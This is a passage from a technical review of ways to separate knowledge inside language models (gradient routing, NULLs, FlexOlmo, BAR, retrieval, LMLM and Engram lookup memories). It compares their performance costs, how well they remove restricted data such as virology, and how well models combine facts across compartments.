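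The evidence is weakest at the largest sizes. Roland and colleagues trained three models of each kind at sizes up to 800 million parameters, but only one at 2 billion and one at 5 billion. At 5 billion parameters, GRAM's ratio on virology with the module open was also unexpectedly high. They attribute this to a change in how they grouped text into batches. With the old grouping, they had repeated restricted text to compensate for a problem. They corrected the grouping only for the largest model but kept repeating the text, so the module learned more virology than they intended. Their graph shows their guess at the proper value as a dotted line. The high ratio should therefore not count as evidence that models with modules become better than undivided models as they grow.

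A model of 5 billion parameters is also much smaller than frontier models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 320 times as many parameters and uses about ten times as many on each token. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* applied gradient routing to models of 8 and 32 billion parameters, the largest so far. But it added adapters to models that were already trained, and aimed to remove unwanted behaviour, so its results provide little evidence of how much dividing knowledge from the start of training reduces performance.

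### A compartment for every Wikipedia article

GRAM needs a new block of weights for each compartment, which would be impractical for millions of compartments. NULLs (natively unlearnable language models), the method of Ghosal and colleagues, lets compartments overlap. Each feed-forward layer of their Wikipedia model had a shared backbone of 500 neurons and a pool of 8,000 others, called sinks. A random number generator seeded with each article's title picked 100 sinks for that article. Only the backbone and those 100 sinks were active and updated when the model trained on the article.

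Two articles shared only about one of their 100 sinks on average, but there were about six million articles, so each sink served around 75,000 of them. The separation works because other articles interfere less with an article's sinks than with the backbone. Suppose only one article mentions that a certain village has a clock museum. Both the backbone and the article's sinks start to learn this, but every other article also changes the backbone, while only a small fraction of them change any given sink. The sinks therefore learn the fact first. Once the model predicts it correctly, there is no error left to push the backbone to store it. A fact that many articles mention keeps producing errors in other articles until the backbone learns it. Nobody has to label which facts are general, and unlike in GRAM, no mask stops the backbone from learning.

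Ghosal and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model on seven passes through Wikipedia, about 32 billion tokens in total. They tested it by turning sentences into fill-in-the-blank questions and comparing the probability of the right answer with the average probability of plausible wrong ones. To simulate deleting an article, they switched on the sinks of the most similar other article instead. The model kept facts that appeared in several articles but lost most facts that appeared in only one. Most of the single-article facts it kept were ones that a model retrained without the article could also guess. In a second experiment, they gave the Harry Potter books their own set of sinks. With those sinks switched off, the model's loss on the books matched that of a model that had never been trained on them.

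The claim that NULLs does not reduce general ability rests mainly on four multiple-choice tests. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for NULLs and for a standard model with the same number of parameters.

| Test | NULLs | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 42.8 ± 0.9 | 43.4 ± 1.0 |
| Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 53.0 ± 1.4 | 51.0 ± 1.5 |
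| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 64.3 ± 1.1 | 64.5 ± 1.0 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 63.9 ± 1.6 | 63.1 ± 1.5 |
| Average | 56.0 | 55.5 |

These figures show no sign of a performance loss, but they couldn't reveal a small one. Winogrande offers two answers to each question, so guessing scores 50, and neither model does much better. The margins of error are about what the number of test questions alone would produce, so they leave out differences between training runs. Even without such differences, NULLs could be about a point worse on average and still produce this table. None of the tests requires multi-step reasoning, where EMO fell furthest behind its standard counterpart.

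Ghosal and colleagues also found that NULLs retained about as many single-article facts as the standard model, though this depends on the number of sinks per article. In models trained on a quarter of Wikipedia, the right answer was on average about as likely as the wrong ones with 50 sinks per article, and almost six times as likely with 250.

The harder problem is deciding which sinks to switch on. In the experiments, the researchers knew which article each question came from. In normal use, the system would convert the user's text into a list of numbers, compare it with a similar list for every source, and switch on the sinks of the closest match. The better NULLs is at removing an article, the more facts the model loses when the system chooses the wrong sinks. In the deletion test, switching on the sinks of the second most similar article instead of the most similar one was enough to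 lose most of the facts found only in the most similar one.

Some questions have no single right module to switch on. For example, the model may need facts from two articles to say which of two obscure composers was born first. Ghosal and colleagues leave such questions to future work. GRAM avoids the problem by switching on every module the user is allowed to use. NULLs can't easily do the same, because switching on six million sets of sinks would activate the entire pool at once, which never happened in training.

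Permanent deletion is difficult for a similar reason. Ghosal and colleagues note that a developer can set an article's sinks to zero, but each deletion removes 1.25% of the pool, and those sinks are shared with other articles. After 55 deletions, about half of the pool would be gone. A developer with thousands of removal requests would have to leave the weights in place and block each article's sinks from being chosen together. That may be enough if a company runs the model on its own computers, but not if it releases the weights.

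### What the low costs depend on

As a rough rule, the core's compute ratio in these experiments falls by about the share of the training text that the core cannot learn from. The table compares this rule with the measured results on general text.

| Experiment | Text withheld from the core | Ratio by the rule | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, spread 1 | 0% | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| GRAM, 800 million parameters | about 2% | 0.98 | about 1 |
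| SGTM, biology | 4% | 0.96 | 0.94 or 0.95 |
| Stories, main experiment | 6% | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Stories, spread 0 | 8% | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Stories, 20% of text set apart | 14% | 0.86 | about 0.88 |

The pattern suggests that GRAM's realistic models lost so little mainly because they isolated very little text. Restricted text equalled only 1% of the core's text, and the core still learned from half of the restricted batches. But six points with errors of up to about 0.03 can't establish a law, and the SGTM figure uses a different measure of compute.

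Whether 1% is realistic depends on the purpose. Shilov and colleagues think even their 3.7% is probably more than the share of hazardous text in real training data, so a developer who wants to restrict only dangerous knowledge can expect a small penalty. A company that wanted separate modules for law, medicine, finance and engineering would have to set apart far more text. If the rule held, withholding 20% of the text from the core would waste about a fifth of the training budget. That would be expensive for a frontier developer, but it would increase the model's loss only slightly.

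The rule covers only the average over general text, and the subjects closest to a compartment can lose much more, as medicine and chemistry did with SGTM. Roland and colleagues did not report results for immunology or other subjects close to their four. Suppose immunology makes up 0.5% of the general text and its loss rises by 0.2 nats, which makes the correct token about 18% less likely on average. The loss on all general text would rise by only 0.001 nats, changing the ratio by around 0.01. Anthropic acknowledges that some dual-use knowledge may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

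Nobody has yet tested these methods on a finished assistant. The SGTM and GRAM results measure only loss, so they don't show whether a divided model is worse at writing a working program or planning an experiment. None of the models in the three papers went through instruction tuning, the further training on example conversations that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. This stage could weaken the separation or make the modules less useful. If the core learns from conversations about viruses, it may pick up some of the virology that the developer wanted to confine. If only the virology module learns from them, it may have to learn from a few conversations the skills that the core learned from many.

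## Experts trained separately and joined afterwards

SGTM, GRAM and NULLs train all their compartments in one run, so a single developer needs to have all the text. A hospital that can't share its patient records therefore can't take part. Training everything in one run also doesn't help a company that wants to add a skill to a finished model. Both would have to train a compartment separately and attach it later. Separate training is also a harder test of whether a system can combine what its parts have learned, because the parts have never run together before they are joined.

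### From DEMix to Branch-Train-MiX

DEMix gives each domain its own feed-forward network, or expert, in every layer, but trains the attention layers on text from all the domains. The experts therefore learn to work with the same attention layers, and the developer still needs all the text at once.

In Branch-Train-Merge, developers copy a partly trained model several times and train each copy independently on a different domain. To answer a question, the system runs several copies and averages their predictions, giving more weight to the copies that best predict the user's text. If a mathematics copy gives a token a probability of 0.6, a code copy gives it 0.2, and their weights are 0.75 and 0.25, the combined probability is 0.5. The copies share only their final predictions, so none can use another's intermediate results.

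Branch-Train-MiX trains copies in the same way, then combines them into a mixture-of-experts model. It uses the copies' feed-forward networks as experts, averages their attention layers, and trains the combined model on text from all the domains. This last stage trains the parts to work together, but it requires access to everyone's data and lets every expert learn from every domain, so the experts no longer keep the domains separate.

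### How FlexOlmo joins experts without sharing data

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, found a way to do without joint training on private data. Their method has four steps.

1. A developer trains an ordinary dense model on public text and gives it to every data owner. In the main experiments, this model had 7 billion parameters and learned from a trillion tokens.
2. Each owner builds a model with two experts per layer, both copied from the public model's feed-forward network. The owner freezes one expert and the attention layers, and trains the other expert on private text, for 50 billion tokens in the experiments.
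3. The owner also trains a list of numbers that tells the router which tokens suit the new expert.
4. The developer puts all the experts and their router numbers into one model.

The frozen public model keeps the experts compatible. Each private expert learns to work with the same public expert and attention layers, so it can work with other private experts it was not trained with. With no further training after the experts were joined, the combined model averaged 46.7 on a set of benchmarks. A version without this coordinated training averaged 38.8, barely above the public model's 36.9.

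The router gives each private expert the score

sᵢ = rᵢ · x + bᵢ

where x represents the token, rᵢ is the expert's list of numbers, and bᵢ is a negative correction. Each rᵢ starts as an average of numerical summaries of the owner's documents, so a mathematical text tends to score highly for the mathematics expert. The correction is there because each owner has compared a private expert only with the public one, never with the other private experts. Suppose a token scores 1.0 for the public expert and, before correction, 1.5 for mathematics and 1.1 for news. A correction of −0.2 lowers the last two to 1.3 and 0.9, so the news expert no longer ranks above the public one on such weak evidence.

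To withdraw a dataset, the developer deletes its expert and that expert's router numbers. This removes everything the model learned from the dataset, because no other weights were trained on it. The optional final round of router training, which raised the benchmark average from 46.7 to 47.8, uses only public text. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news stories and hardly changed on other tasks.

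This guarantee covers a dataset but not its subject, which the model can also learn from public text. The public model scored 76.0 on news writing without any news expert, compared with 80.7 for the complete model. The guarantee is enough for a publisher who wants its articles out of the model. A developer who wants to restrict virology would also have to remove virology from the public text, which raises the same labelling problems as data filtering.

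Sharing an expert can also reveal some of its training text. Shi and colleagues prompted the model with the openings of 10,000 documents from the mathematics data, and it produced a close match to the original text for 0.7% of them. A model not trained on the data did so for 0.1%.

### FlexOlmo compared with joint training

To measure how much the separation reduced performance, the researchers trained an unrestricted mixture-of-experts model on all the text together, starting from the same public model. The table shows results with four experts (public text, mathematics, educational text and code). The average covers eight groups of tests.

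| Model | Average | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 36.9 | 8.1 | 1.0 |
| Branch-Train-Merge | 43.4 | 21.2 | 22.3 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 | 50.7 | 17.3 |
| Unrestricted, equal compute | 46.3 | 49.4 | 22.2 |
| Unrestricted, twice the compute | 51.5 | 53.4 | 27.0 |

With equal compute, FlexOlmo scored 1.5 points higher than the unrestricted model. That lead is small for tests that used only 100 questions per task, and the unrestricted model had seen half as much text because it needs about twice as much compute per token. When it trained on the same amount of text as FlexOlmo, using twice the compute, it beat FlexOlmo on all eight groups of tests. Separation therefore seems to reduce performance little when compute is the limit and more when text is the limit. Longpre and colleagues found much the same for languages, where sharing reduced the amount of text needed but barely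 reduced the compute.

The researchers also tested Branch-Train-MiX, which averaged 40.0, but they had to run its joint stage on public text alone, so the result is weak evidence of how well the original method performs.

Wang and colleagues argue that training separate experts on fixed subjects restricts what a model can learn, and Ghosal and colleagues argue that it stops a model from using what it learns from one source to learn from another. The 3.7-point gap is compatible with both arguments, but the extra compute could also explain it. FlexOlmo is a mild test of either argument, because its experts did not learn from scratch. Each one built on a shared public model that had already learned from 20 times as much text as the expert did.

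In a larger version with eight experts, joining them weakened some skills. The mathematics expert alone scored 53.1 on mathematics, while the complete model scored 48.5. Scores also fell from 21.0 to 17.2 on code and from 67.5 to 62.2 on poetry. But on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, the complete model scored 30.9, and no single expert scored above 27.0. Shi and colleagues take such results as evidence of synergy between experts, but the results may only show that the model can pick a suitable expert for each question, which is easier than combining two experts' knowledge to answer a single question.

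The model also takes more computation to run than the public model, because it uses 20 billion of its 37 billion parameters on every token, compared with 7 billion for the public model. In a further experiment, a three-expert FlexOlmo averaged 52.8 and a dense model with the same training budget averaged 49.8, but FlexOlmo needed 2.5 times as much computation to produce an answer.

### Adding and upgrading skills after pretraining

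FlexOlmo's experts learned only to predict text. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Its method, BAR (Branch-Adapt-Route), starts from a finished 7-billion-parameter chat model and adds experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety. The mathematics and code experts went through mid-training (further pretraining on a large amount of specialist text), then instruction tuning, then reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The tool-use and safety experts received only instruction tuning.

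FlexOlmo's rule of freezing everything except the new expert failed in the training stages after pretraining. Tool use requires new tokens, such as those that mark a function call, and a model with frozen token representations couldn't learn them. Training raised its tool-use score only from 19.6 to 20.3, compared with 46.4 when those representations were unfrozen. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, the model made no progress while the shared layers were frozen. Morrison and colleagues suggest that pretraining mainly adds knowledge, which feed-forward layers can hold, while the later stages change behaviour more broadly, including what the attention layers do.

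BAR therefore lets each expert's reinforcement learning change the shared layers. To join the experts, the developer averages their versions of those layers, then trains only the router, using 5% of the instruction data from all the domains.

Averaging the attention layers weakens the compartments, because the averaged layers contain traces of the mathematics and code training. Deleting the mathematics expert therefore no longer removes everything the model learned from that data. A developer who has kept the separate versions could average them again without the mathematics one and retrain the router, which should take little compute, but someone who has only the joined model could not. Morrison and colleagues didn't test removal, since their aim was to add and improve skills.

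Each expert's training also had to repeat general material. When the mathematics expert's instruction tuning used only mathematical conversations, it scored 15.7 on general chat. Mixing in general conversations raised the score to 40.9. BAR therefore requires some of the relearning that critics of compartments predict.

The table compares BAR with other ways of adding the same four skills. The overall score averages seven categories, four of which are shown.

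| Model | Overall | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.3 | 48.9 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 51.3 |
| BAR | 49.1 | 38.7 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 94.0 |
| Branch-Train-MiX | 46.7 | 36.4 | 62.1 | 32.1 | 93.9 |
| Retrained without mid-training | 47.8 | 43.9 | 48.7 | 43.6 | 92.8 |
| Retrained with mid-training | 50.5 | 43.2 | 55.9 | 59.6 | 90.4 |

BAR scored 1.4 points below full retraining, mostly because it did nearly 10 points worse on code. It did better on safety, which later training on mathematics and code can erode in an undivided model. Branch-Train-MiX, whose experts could diverge more from one another, was best at mathematics but much worse at code. Like FlexOlmo, BAR has an advantage in size, because it runs five experts on every token, whereas the model retrained without mid-training was a dense model with 7 billion parameters.

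Adding experts with BAR barely changed the knowledge score but lowered the chat score from 48.9 to 38.7, even though Morrison and colleagues say that BAR adds skills without harming existing ones. Retraining also lowered the chat score, but only by about half as much.

Replacing an older code expert with a newer one raised the code score from 33.4 to 49.9, and no other category changed by more than 2 points. Adding or replacing one expert also takes much less training than retraining on every domain. If all domains are the same size, adding four of them one after another takes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 rounds of domain training with full retraining, but only four with BAR. For 20 domains, the figures are 210 and 20. The saving disappears when developers upgrade the core, because they currently have to retrain all the experts to fit it.

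### Questions that need two separately learned facts

Benchmark averages can't show whether a model combines knowledge from two places, so researchers use two-hop questions, which require the model to recall one fact and use it to find a second. For example, to say where Russ's spouse was born, a model has to recall whom Russ married and then where that person was born.

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught four models, including GPT-4o, invented facts of this kind. They put the marriage and the birthplace in separate documents, each paraphrased 30 times. For 450 of the 693 couples, the training data also included the two-hop question with its answer, so that the models could learn to combine the facts. The researchers then tested the models on the other 243 couples.

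The models had learned the individual facts, and they usually answered correctly when they could write out the intermediate step. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than guessing. Making one model store the marriages in earlier layers than the birthplaces didn't help.

Performance rose above chance when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt, and when one of them came from pretraining. For instance, after Balesni and colleagues taught a model that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, it could sometimes name the creator of that person's favourite language. The model answered about 20% of such questions correctly without written reasoning. It knew the second fact, such as who created Scala, about 65% of the time, so it combined the facts in roughly a third of the cases where it could have.

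Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, traced the failure in an eight-layer model trained on artificial symbols. In a two-hop question, the first five layers worked out the intermediate answer (the spouse), and the later layers used it to find the final one. But when the model learned a single fact, such as a birthplace, the early layers found the answer and the later layers only passed it on, so the later layers never learned to look up that fact. The model could answer a new two-hop question only if the second fact had been the second step of another question in training.

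Zhang and colleagues largely solved the problem by sharing weights between the first four layers and the last four, so the model in effect ran the same layers twice. This made facts learned by the early layers available in the second pass. The modified model generalised to every type of two-hop question they tested.

Experiments with ordinary English support the same conclusion. For *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) wrote biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a closest friend and an enemy, and pretrained small models on them. The models recalled 97% of the individual facts but answered only about 1% of two-hop questions, such as when someone's closest friend was born. The researchers then added sentences that combined two facts, but only about some of the people. Accuracy on two-hop questions rose to as much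 as 76% for those people but never exceeded 2% for everyone else. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models had learned associations about particular people, not a general skill of combining facts.

Larger models do better on real facts. Redwood Research tested questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died (86, so the answer is radon). Without written reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions correctly, compared with 31% and 7% for Claude Opus 4. These models learned their facts from enormous amounts of text, where a well-known fact appears in many contexts and may often have been one step in a longer inference. A specialist fact that appears in only a few papers has had fewer chances to be used this way.

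The models in these studies failed to combine facts stored in the same set of weights, so compartments didn't cause the failure. An ordinary model trained on some papers about viruses and others about hospital computers can have the same difficulty. But compartments could make it worse. Models learn to combine two subjects from text that connects them, and a developer has to decide which module to train on that text. If only the virology module is trained on a paper about computer failures in hospitals, the cybersecurity module doesn't learn from it how to work with virology.

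Written reasoning is the most practical remedy. Once the model has written down the spouse's name, the rest is an ordinary one-step question. A system with compartments could work the same way, taking one fact from the virology module, writing it down, and using it to find another in the cybersecurity module. GRAM's modules can at least be open together without harming each other. None of these experiments put the two facts in different modules, so how well this would work is still a guess. It also takes extra computation, and it helps only if the model detects that it needs the second fact.

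### Groups of agents that each hold part of the information

The parts are even more separate when they are whole AI agents that communicate in ordinary language. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, tested whether such groups can pool what they know. In one task, four agents choose whether to send people in an emergency to a hill, a town reached through a tunnel, or a city reached over a bridge. All four know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails up the hill, so the hill looks like a poor choice. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a fire has stopped the truck. The agents must combine the first two facts to rule out the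 bridge and the last two to rule out the tunnel, which leaves the hill as the best choice.

Across 65 tasks and 15 models, groups of agents with the information divided among them chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, while a single agent with all the information chose correctly 80.7% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best in groups, at 67.1%, but scored about 98% alone. On three of the tasks, human groups also did worse, choosing correctly 38.5% of the time after discussion, compared with 60.4% for individuals with all the facts.

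The agents mostly failed to mention facts that only they knew. On 18 of the tasks, GPT-4.1 groups scored 3.7% in ordinary discussion and 92.6% when the researchers made every agent state all its information at the start, so the agents could combine facts once they were shared. A simple procedure closed most of the gap without requiring agents to state everything. Each agent had two rounds to share one or two relevant facts and say why the leading option might be wrong, and then summarised the evidence before voting. This raised GPT-4.1's score to 80.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3% to 72.7%.

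These tasks are designed to be hard. The shared facts favour a wrong answer, nobody tells the agents that their information differs, and the researchers kept only generated tasks on which agents with partial information usually fail. In a system with deliberate compartments, the developer knows which agent specialises in what and can tell the other agents. On the three tasks where Li and colleagues told GPT-4.1 agents that their information might differ, accuracy rose, but only to 36.7%.

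Full disclosure would also be impossible with real compartments. An agent in these tasks holds a handful of facts, but a virology agent would hold millions and would have to work out which were relevant or wait for another agent to ask. If the compartment is meant to restrict dangerous knowledge, the agent shouldn't disclose everything anyway. Modules inside one network avoid part of this difficulty because every open module adds its output at every layer, with no separate step to decide whether to share it.

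### Opening the wrong compartment

Even well-trained compartments are useless if the system doesn't open them when it needs them. If a system opens the right compartment with probability p, and a task needs n of them, the chance that all of them are open is

P = pⁿ

assuming that the errors are independent. With p = 0.95 and n = 3, this is 0.95³, or about 86%. An error rate of 5% per compartment becomes a failure rate of 14% for the task.

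Errors may not be independent. A system that misreads a question might miss all three compartments at once, and it would then get all three right on up to 95% of tasks. If its errors never coincided, it would get all three right on 85% of tasks, so independence is close to the worst case for a given p.

Changes to the design can raise the figure considerably:

| Arrangement | Calculation | Chance of having what the task needs |
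|---|---|---|
| Three compartments, each opened 95% of the time | 0.95³ | 86% |
| The shared core already holds one of the three subjects | 0.95² | 90% |
| The core can fill in for a missed compartment half the time | 0.975³ | 93% |
| The system opens several likely compartments, and the right one is among them 99% of the time | 0.99³ | 97% |

A strong shared core reduces the number of compartments a task needs and makes missing one less damaging. But the better the core can fill in for a closed compartment, the less that compartment isolates its knowledge.

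The 95% is only an illustration, and real systems can do much worse. In one comparison, Shi and colleagues used a general-purpose language model to pick a single specialist model for each question. The system scored 41.5 on mathematics with one picker and 21.5 with another. The mathematics specialist scored 50.4 and the others between 6 and 13, so the first picker probably chose it for about three-quarters of the mathematics questions and the second for about a third or fewer. If each needed compartment were opened 75% of the time, a task that needs three would have all of them open only 42% of the time.

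FlexOlmo's router chooses several experts for each token at each layer, so one bad choice matters less. Its MMLU score rose as more experts ran on each token, up to four, and then levelled off. BAR needed almost all of its experts running to score well. With only the original model and the mathematics expert installed and running, it scored 57.9 on mathematics. With all five experts installed, it scored 23.4 when two ran on each token and 55.1 when four did. The mathematics expert was installed in all three tests, so the router probably wasn't choosing it often enough, although it may also have learned to rely on blends of more than two experts. Morrison and colleagues say that better routing is needed to reduce the computation required to run the model.

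GRAM avoids these errors by opening every permitted compartment, but doing this with dozens of full-sized experts would require a lot of computation on every token.

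## Keeping facts in an external or lookup memory

A system that keeps its facts in an external store doesn't need to keep many experts open, because it reads only a few entries at a time and the rest just take up space. But moving facts into a store makes sense only if a network can reason well about facts it hasn't memorised.

### Why facts might be separable from reasoning

In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) explain the idea with a sentence about Napoleon's birth on 15 August 1769 in Ajaccio. Part of the sentence depends on general knowledge, such as the fact that everyone has a mother and a birthplace, which helps a model predict many other sentences. The date, the town and his mother's name help with very few. In the accounting used earlier, these details are nearly all U and hardly any S, so separating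 them should prevent little transfer.

Storing facts in shared weights is inefficient, because a network usually has to see a fact many times to remember it. A network that could look up rare facts might need fewer parameters, or it could keep the same number and use more of them for grammar, common sense and reasoning.

The main objection is that reasoning often starts from facts. Suppose a patient has a fever after sweeping out a barn. A doctor who doesn't know that rodents carry hantavirus has no reason to look up hantavirus.

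### Retrieving documents

The best-known kind of external memory is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which keeps the facts in ordinary documents.

1. The developer splits the documents into passages. An embedding model converts each passage into a list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. The system converts the user's question into a list in the same way.
3. It scores each passage by cosine similarity, (q · d) ÷ (‖q‖ × ‖d‖), where q is the list for the question and d the list for the passage. A score of 1 means that the lists point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means that they are unrelated.
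4. It places the highest-scoring passages in front of the question, and the language model reads them and answers.

RETRO, which Borgeaud and colleagues introduced in 2022, was an early model that consulted a huge bank of raw text while making its predictions.

Small models gain only modestly from plain retrieval. Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2025) tested it at Apple on a 1.4-billion-parameter model in *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*. Retrieving from the model's own training corpus lowered its average score on tests of specific knowledge from 46.9 to 46.1, while retrieving from Wikipedia raised it to 49.2. Reading the retrieved text also multiplied the computation by 2.3 for the training corpus and 1.7 for Wikipedia. The models had not been instruction-tuned, and Pouransari and colleagues expect a more sophisticated retrieval system to work better with models that have been.

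### Training a model to look facts up

Adding a document store doesn't remove what a network has already learned, so Zhao and colleagues tried to keep facts out of the weights from the start. They call their design LMLM, which they have expanded as both "large memory language model" and "limited memory language model". They had GPT-4o mark the facts in 1,000 documents, then trained a smaller model on the results and used it to mark all of LMLM's training text, about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. This produced a database of 54.6 million facts, each with an entity, a relation and a value, such as Napoleon, birthplace and Ajaccio.

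The training text contains a lookup wherever a marked fact occurs. The training program counts errors on the lookup request and the ordinary text but not on the value that the database returns:

loss = −Σ ln P(token), summing over all tokens except the returned values

The model therefore learns when to query the database and what to request, but is not directly trained to produce the answer from its own weights. When the trained model generates text, it writes a query, the database returns the value for the closest match, and the model continues with that value in its context.

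The table shows results for models of 382 million parameters trained on the same articles, with the much larger Llama 2 for comparison. FactScore is the percentage of claims in generated biographies that a trusted source supports. T-REx tests whether a model can supply a missing fact within its first five words.

| Model | FactScore | T-REx |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 14.0 | 52.0 |
| LMLM with its database | 31.9 | 58.1 |
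| LMLM without its database | 12.8 | 38.5 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 34.0 | 60.5 |

The comparison with the standard model is the fairest one. LMLM comes close to Llama 2, a model 18 times its size, but LMLM was trained only on Wikipedia, which suits these tests, whereas Llama 2 was trained on general web text. On a stricter version of T-REx, which counts only the first predicted token, LMLM scored 34.6, the standard model 34.5 and Llama 2 44.4. On five tests of general language understanding, LMLM did about as well as the standard model.

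Ordinary document retrieval did better than LMLM on T-REx but worse on FactScore. A 355-million-parameter GPT-2 with four Wikipedia articles in its prompt scored 75.8 on T-REx and 20.1 on FactScore, while an LMLM of the same size scored 58.7 and 23.9. The two models seem to differ in training data as well as memory, because the scores listed for the model without retrieval are identical to those of OpenAI's original GPT-2.

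Switching off the database lowered LMLM's T-REx score to 38.5, compared with 52.0 for the standard model, so the weights held fewer facts than usual but still held some. Zhao and colleagues also tested deletion with 200 invented authors. They removed the database entries for 5% of the data, and a statistical test could not distinguish the result from a model that had never learned those facts. Performance on everything else was unchanged. Deletion would be harder with real text, because the weights could still learn any fact that the marking step missed.

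### Engram's lookup tables

Lookup memories can also sit inside the network as trainable numbers. *Memory Layers at Scale* (Berges and colleagues, 2024) raised scores on factual tests by adding such memories to some feed-forward layers. The largest recent experiments use Engram, which Cheng, Tian and colleagues at DeepSeek and Peking University introduced in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026). At each position in the text, an Engram layer works as follows.

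1. It takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens, ignoring differences such as capital letters.
2. A fixed formula, called a hash, converts each sequence into row numbers in eight tables. Different phrases can land on the same row of one table, but they rarely share a row in all eight.
3. The layer reads the 16 rows and joins them into one list of numbers.
4. A gate decides how much of this list to use, and the layer adds that amount to its representation of the text.

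The gate is

α = σ((h · k) ÷ √d)

where h represents the text so far, k is a version of the retrieved list, and d is the length of both. (The layer first rescales h and k to a standard size.) The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. If the phrase is "Princess of Wales" and the retrieved list fits the text well, the number in brackets might be 2, which gives a gate of 0.88. If the list fits badly and the number is −3, the gate is about 0.05 and the layer nearly ignores it.

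Cheng and colleagues varied the split of inactive parameters between experts and lookup tables, while keeping the total number of parameters, the number active on each token and the training compute fixed. With about 9.9 billion parameters in total, the loss was 1.7248 when experts had all of the inactive parameters. Moving about 1.8 billion parameters into tables, which left experts with about 80%, lowered the loss by 0.014 nats to 1.7109. Moving more than that raised the loss again, because the model had too few experts for work that depends on context, which a fixed table can't do. Even so, the model roughly matched the expert-only version when experts had only 40%. Results at 5.7 billion parameters were similar.

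They then trained larger models, each with 3.8 billion active parameters, on 262 billion tokens. The first two models in the table have 26.7 billion parameters in total. The third has a bigger lookup table and 39.5 billion parameters in total.

| Test | Experts only | 5.7-billion-parameter table | 18.5-billion-parameter table |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
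| PopQA (facts, many of them obscure) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| BBH (difficult reasoning problems) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 58.4 | 60.6 | 62.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |

The model with the smaller table beat the expert-only model on all 27 of the study's benchmarks. By the reported scores, it gained 3.0 points on MMLU. The abstract says 3.4, which is the gain on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the exam. Some of the differences could be due to chance, because each model was trained only once and the 3-point lead on HumanEval amounts to five problems. The lead on BBH is too large for the choice of questions to explain. Engram also reached the expert-only model's final loss after 46,000 training steps instead of 50,000, about 8% fewer.

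### Apple's memories grouped by topic

Apple's design stores knowledge by topic instead of by phrase. Pouransari and colleagues automatically sorted 3.2 billion web documents into 16 broad groups, split each group into 16 smaller ones, and repeated the split twice more. Each group at the chosen levels has its own block of feed-forward weights. For each question, the system finds the closest group at each level and attaches the matching blocks to a small, always-active "anchor" model.

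With blocks at the top three levels, of sizes s₁, s₂ and s₃, the numbers of parameters are

attached = s₁ + s₂ + s₃

stored = 16 × s₁ + 256 × s₂ + 4,096 × s₃

The smallest model had an anchor of 160 million parameters and attached 18 million of the 4.6 billion it stored. It attached only 1/256 of the stored parameters because it used sizes in the proportions 256, 64 and 16.

A model with an extra block has more parameters and has trained for longer, so comparing it with the original anchor would overstate the benefit of the memory. The researchers therefore also trained one generic block of the same size, which the model could use for every question. The scores below are averages over seven tests that require specific knowledge.

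| Anchor size | Anchor alone | With the generic block | With blocks chosen by topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 34.1 | 35.7 | 40.3 |
| 410 million | 40.9 | 41.8 | 45.9 |
| 1.4 billion | 49.7 | 51.3 | 54.9 |

Choosing blocks by topic thus added 4.6, 4.1 and 3.6 points. The benefit shrank slightly as the anchor grew, but three sizes are too few to tell whether that would continue. The largest gains were on rare facts. When asked for the atomic numbers of the elements that appeared least often in its training text, the 1.4-billion-parameter model answered 17% correctly by itself and 83% with its memory.

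The memory was most useful when the anchor already had some general knowledge. Training a 160-million-parameter anchor and its memory together from the start gave scores of 39.6 on specific knowledge and 46.7 on common knowledge. Training the anchor alone for the first half of the same total budget raised those scores to 40.3 and 48.7.

### Whether offloading facts improves reasoning

Cheng and colleagues suggest that Engram helps with reasoning because it reduces the work done by the network's early layers. They cite an earlier study of how a model processed the name "Diana, Princess of Wales". The first two layers represented Wales as a country, the fourth represented a royal title, and only the sixth represented Diana herself. A lookup in the second layer could supply much of this information at once, leaving more layers for the rest of the problem.

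Their measurements fit this explanation. When they read predictions from the middle layers, Engram's got close to its final answer at an earlier layer than the expert-only model's did. On names of people and places, Engram's representation at layer 5 was most similar to the expert-only model's at about layer 12. Engram was also better at using long texts, possibly because attention no longer had to assemble common phrases. When the researchers compared versions that had equal loss before long-text training, Engram scored 97.0 on finding several hidden items in a long text, and the expert-only model scored 84.2.

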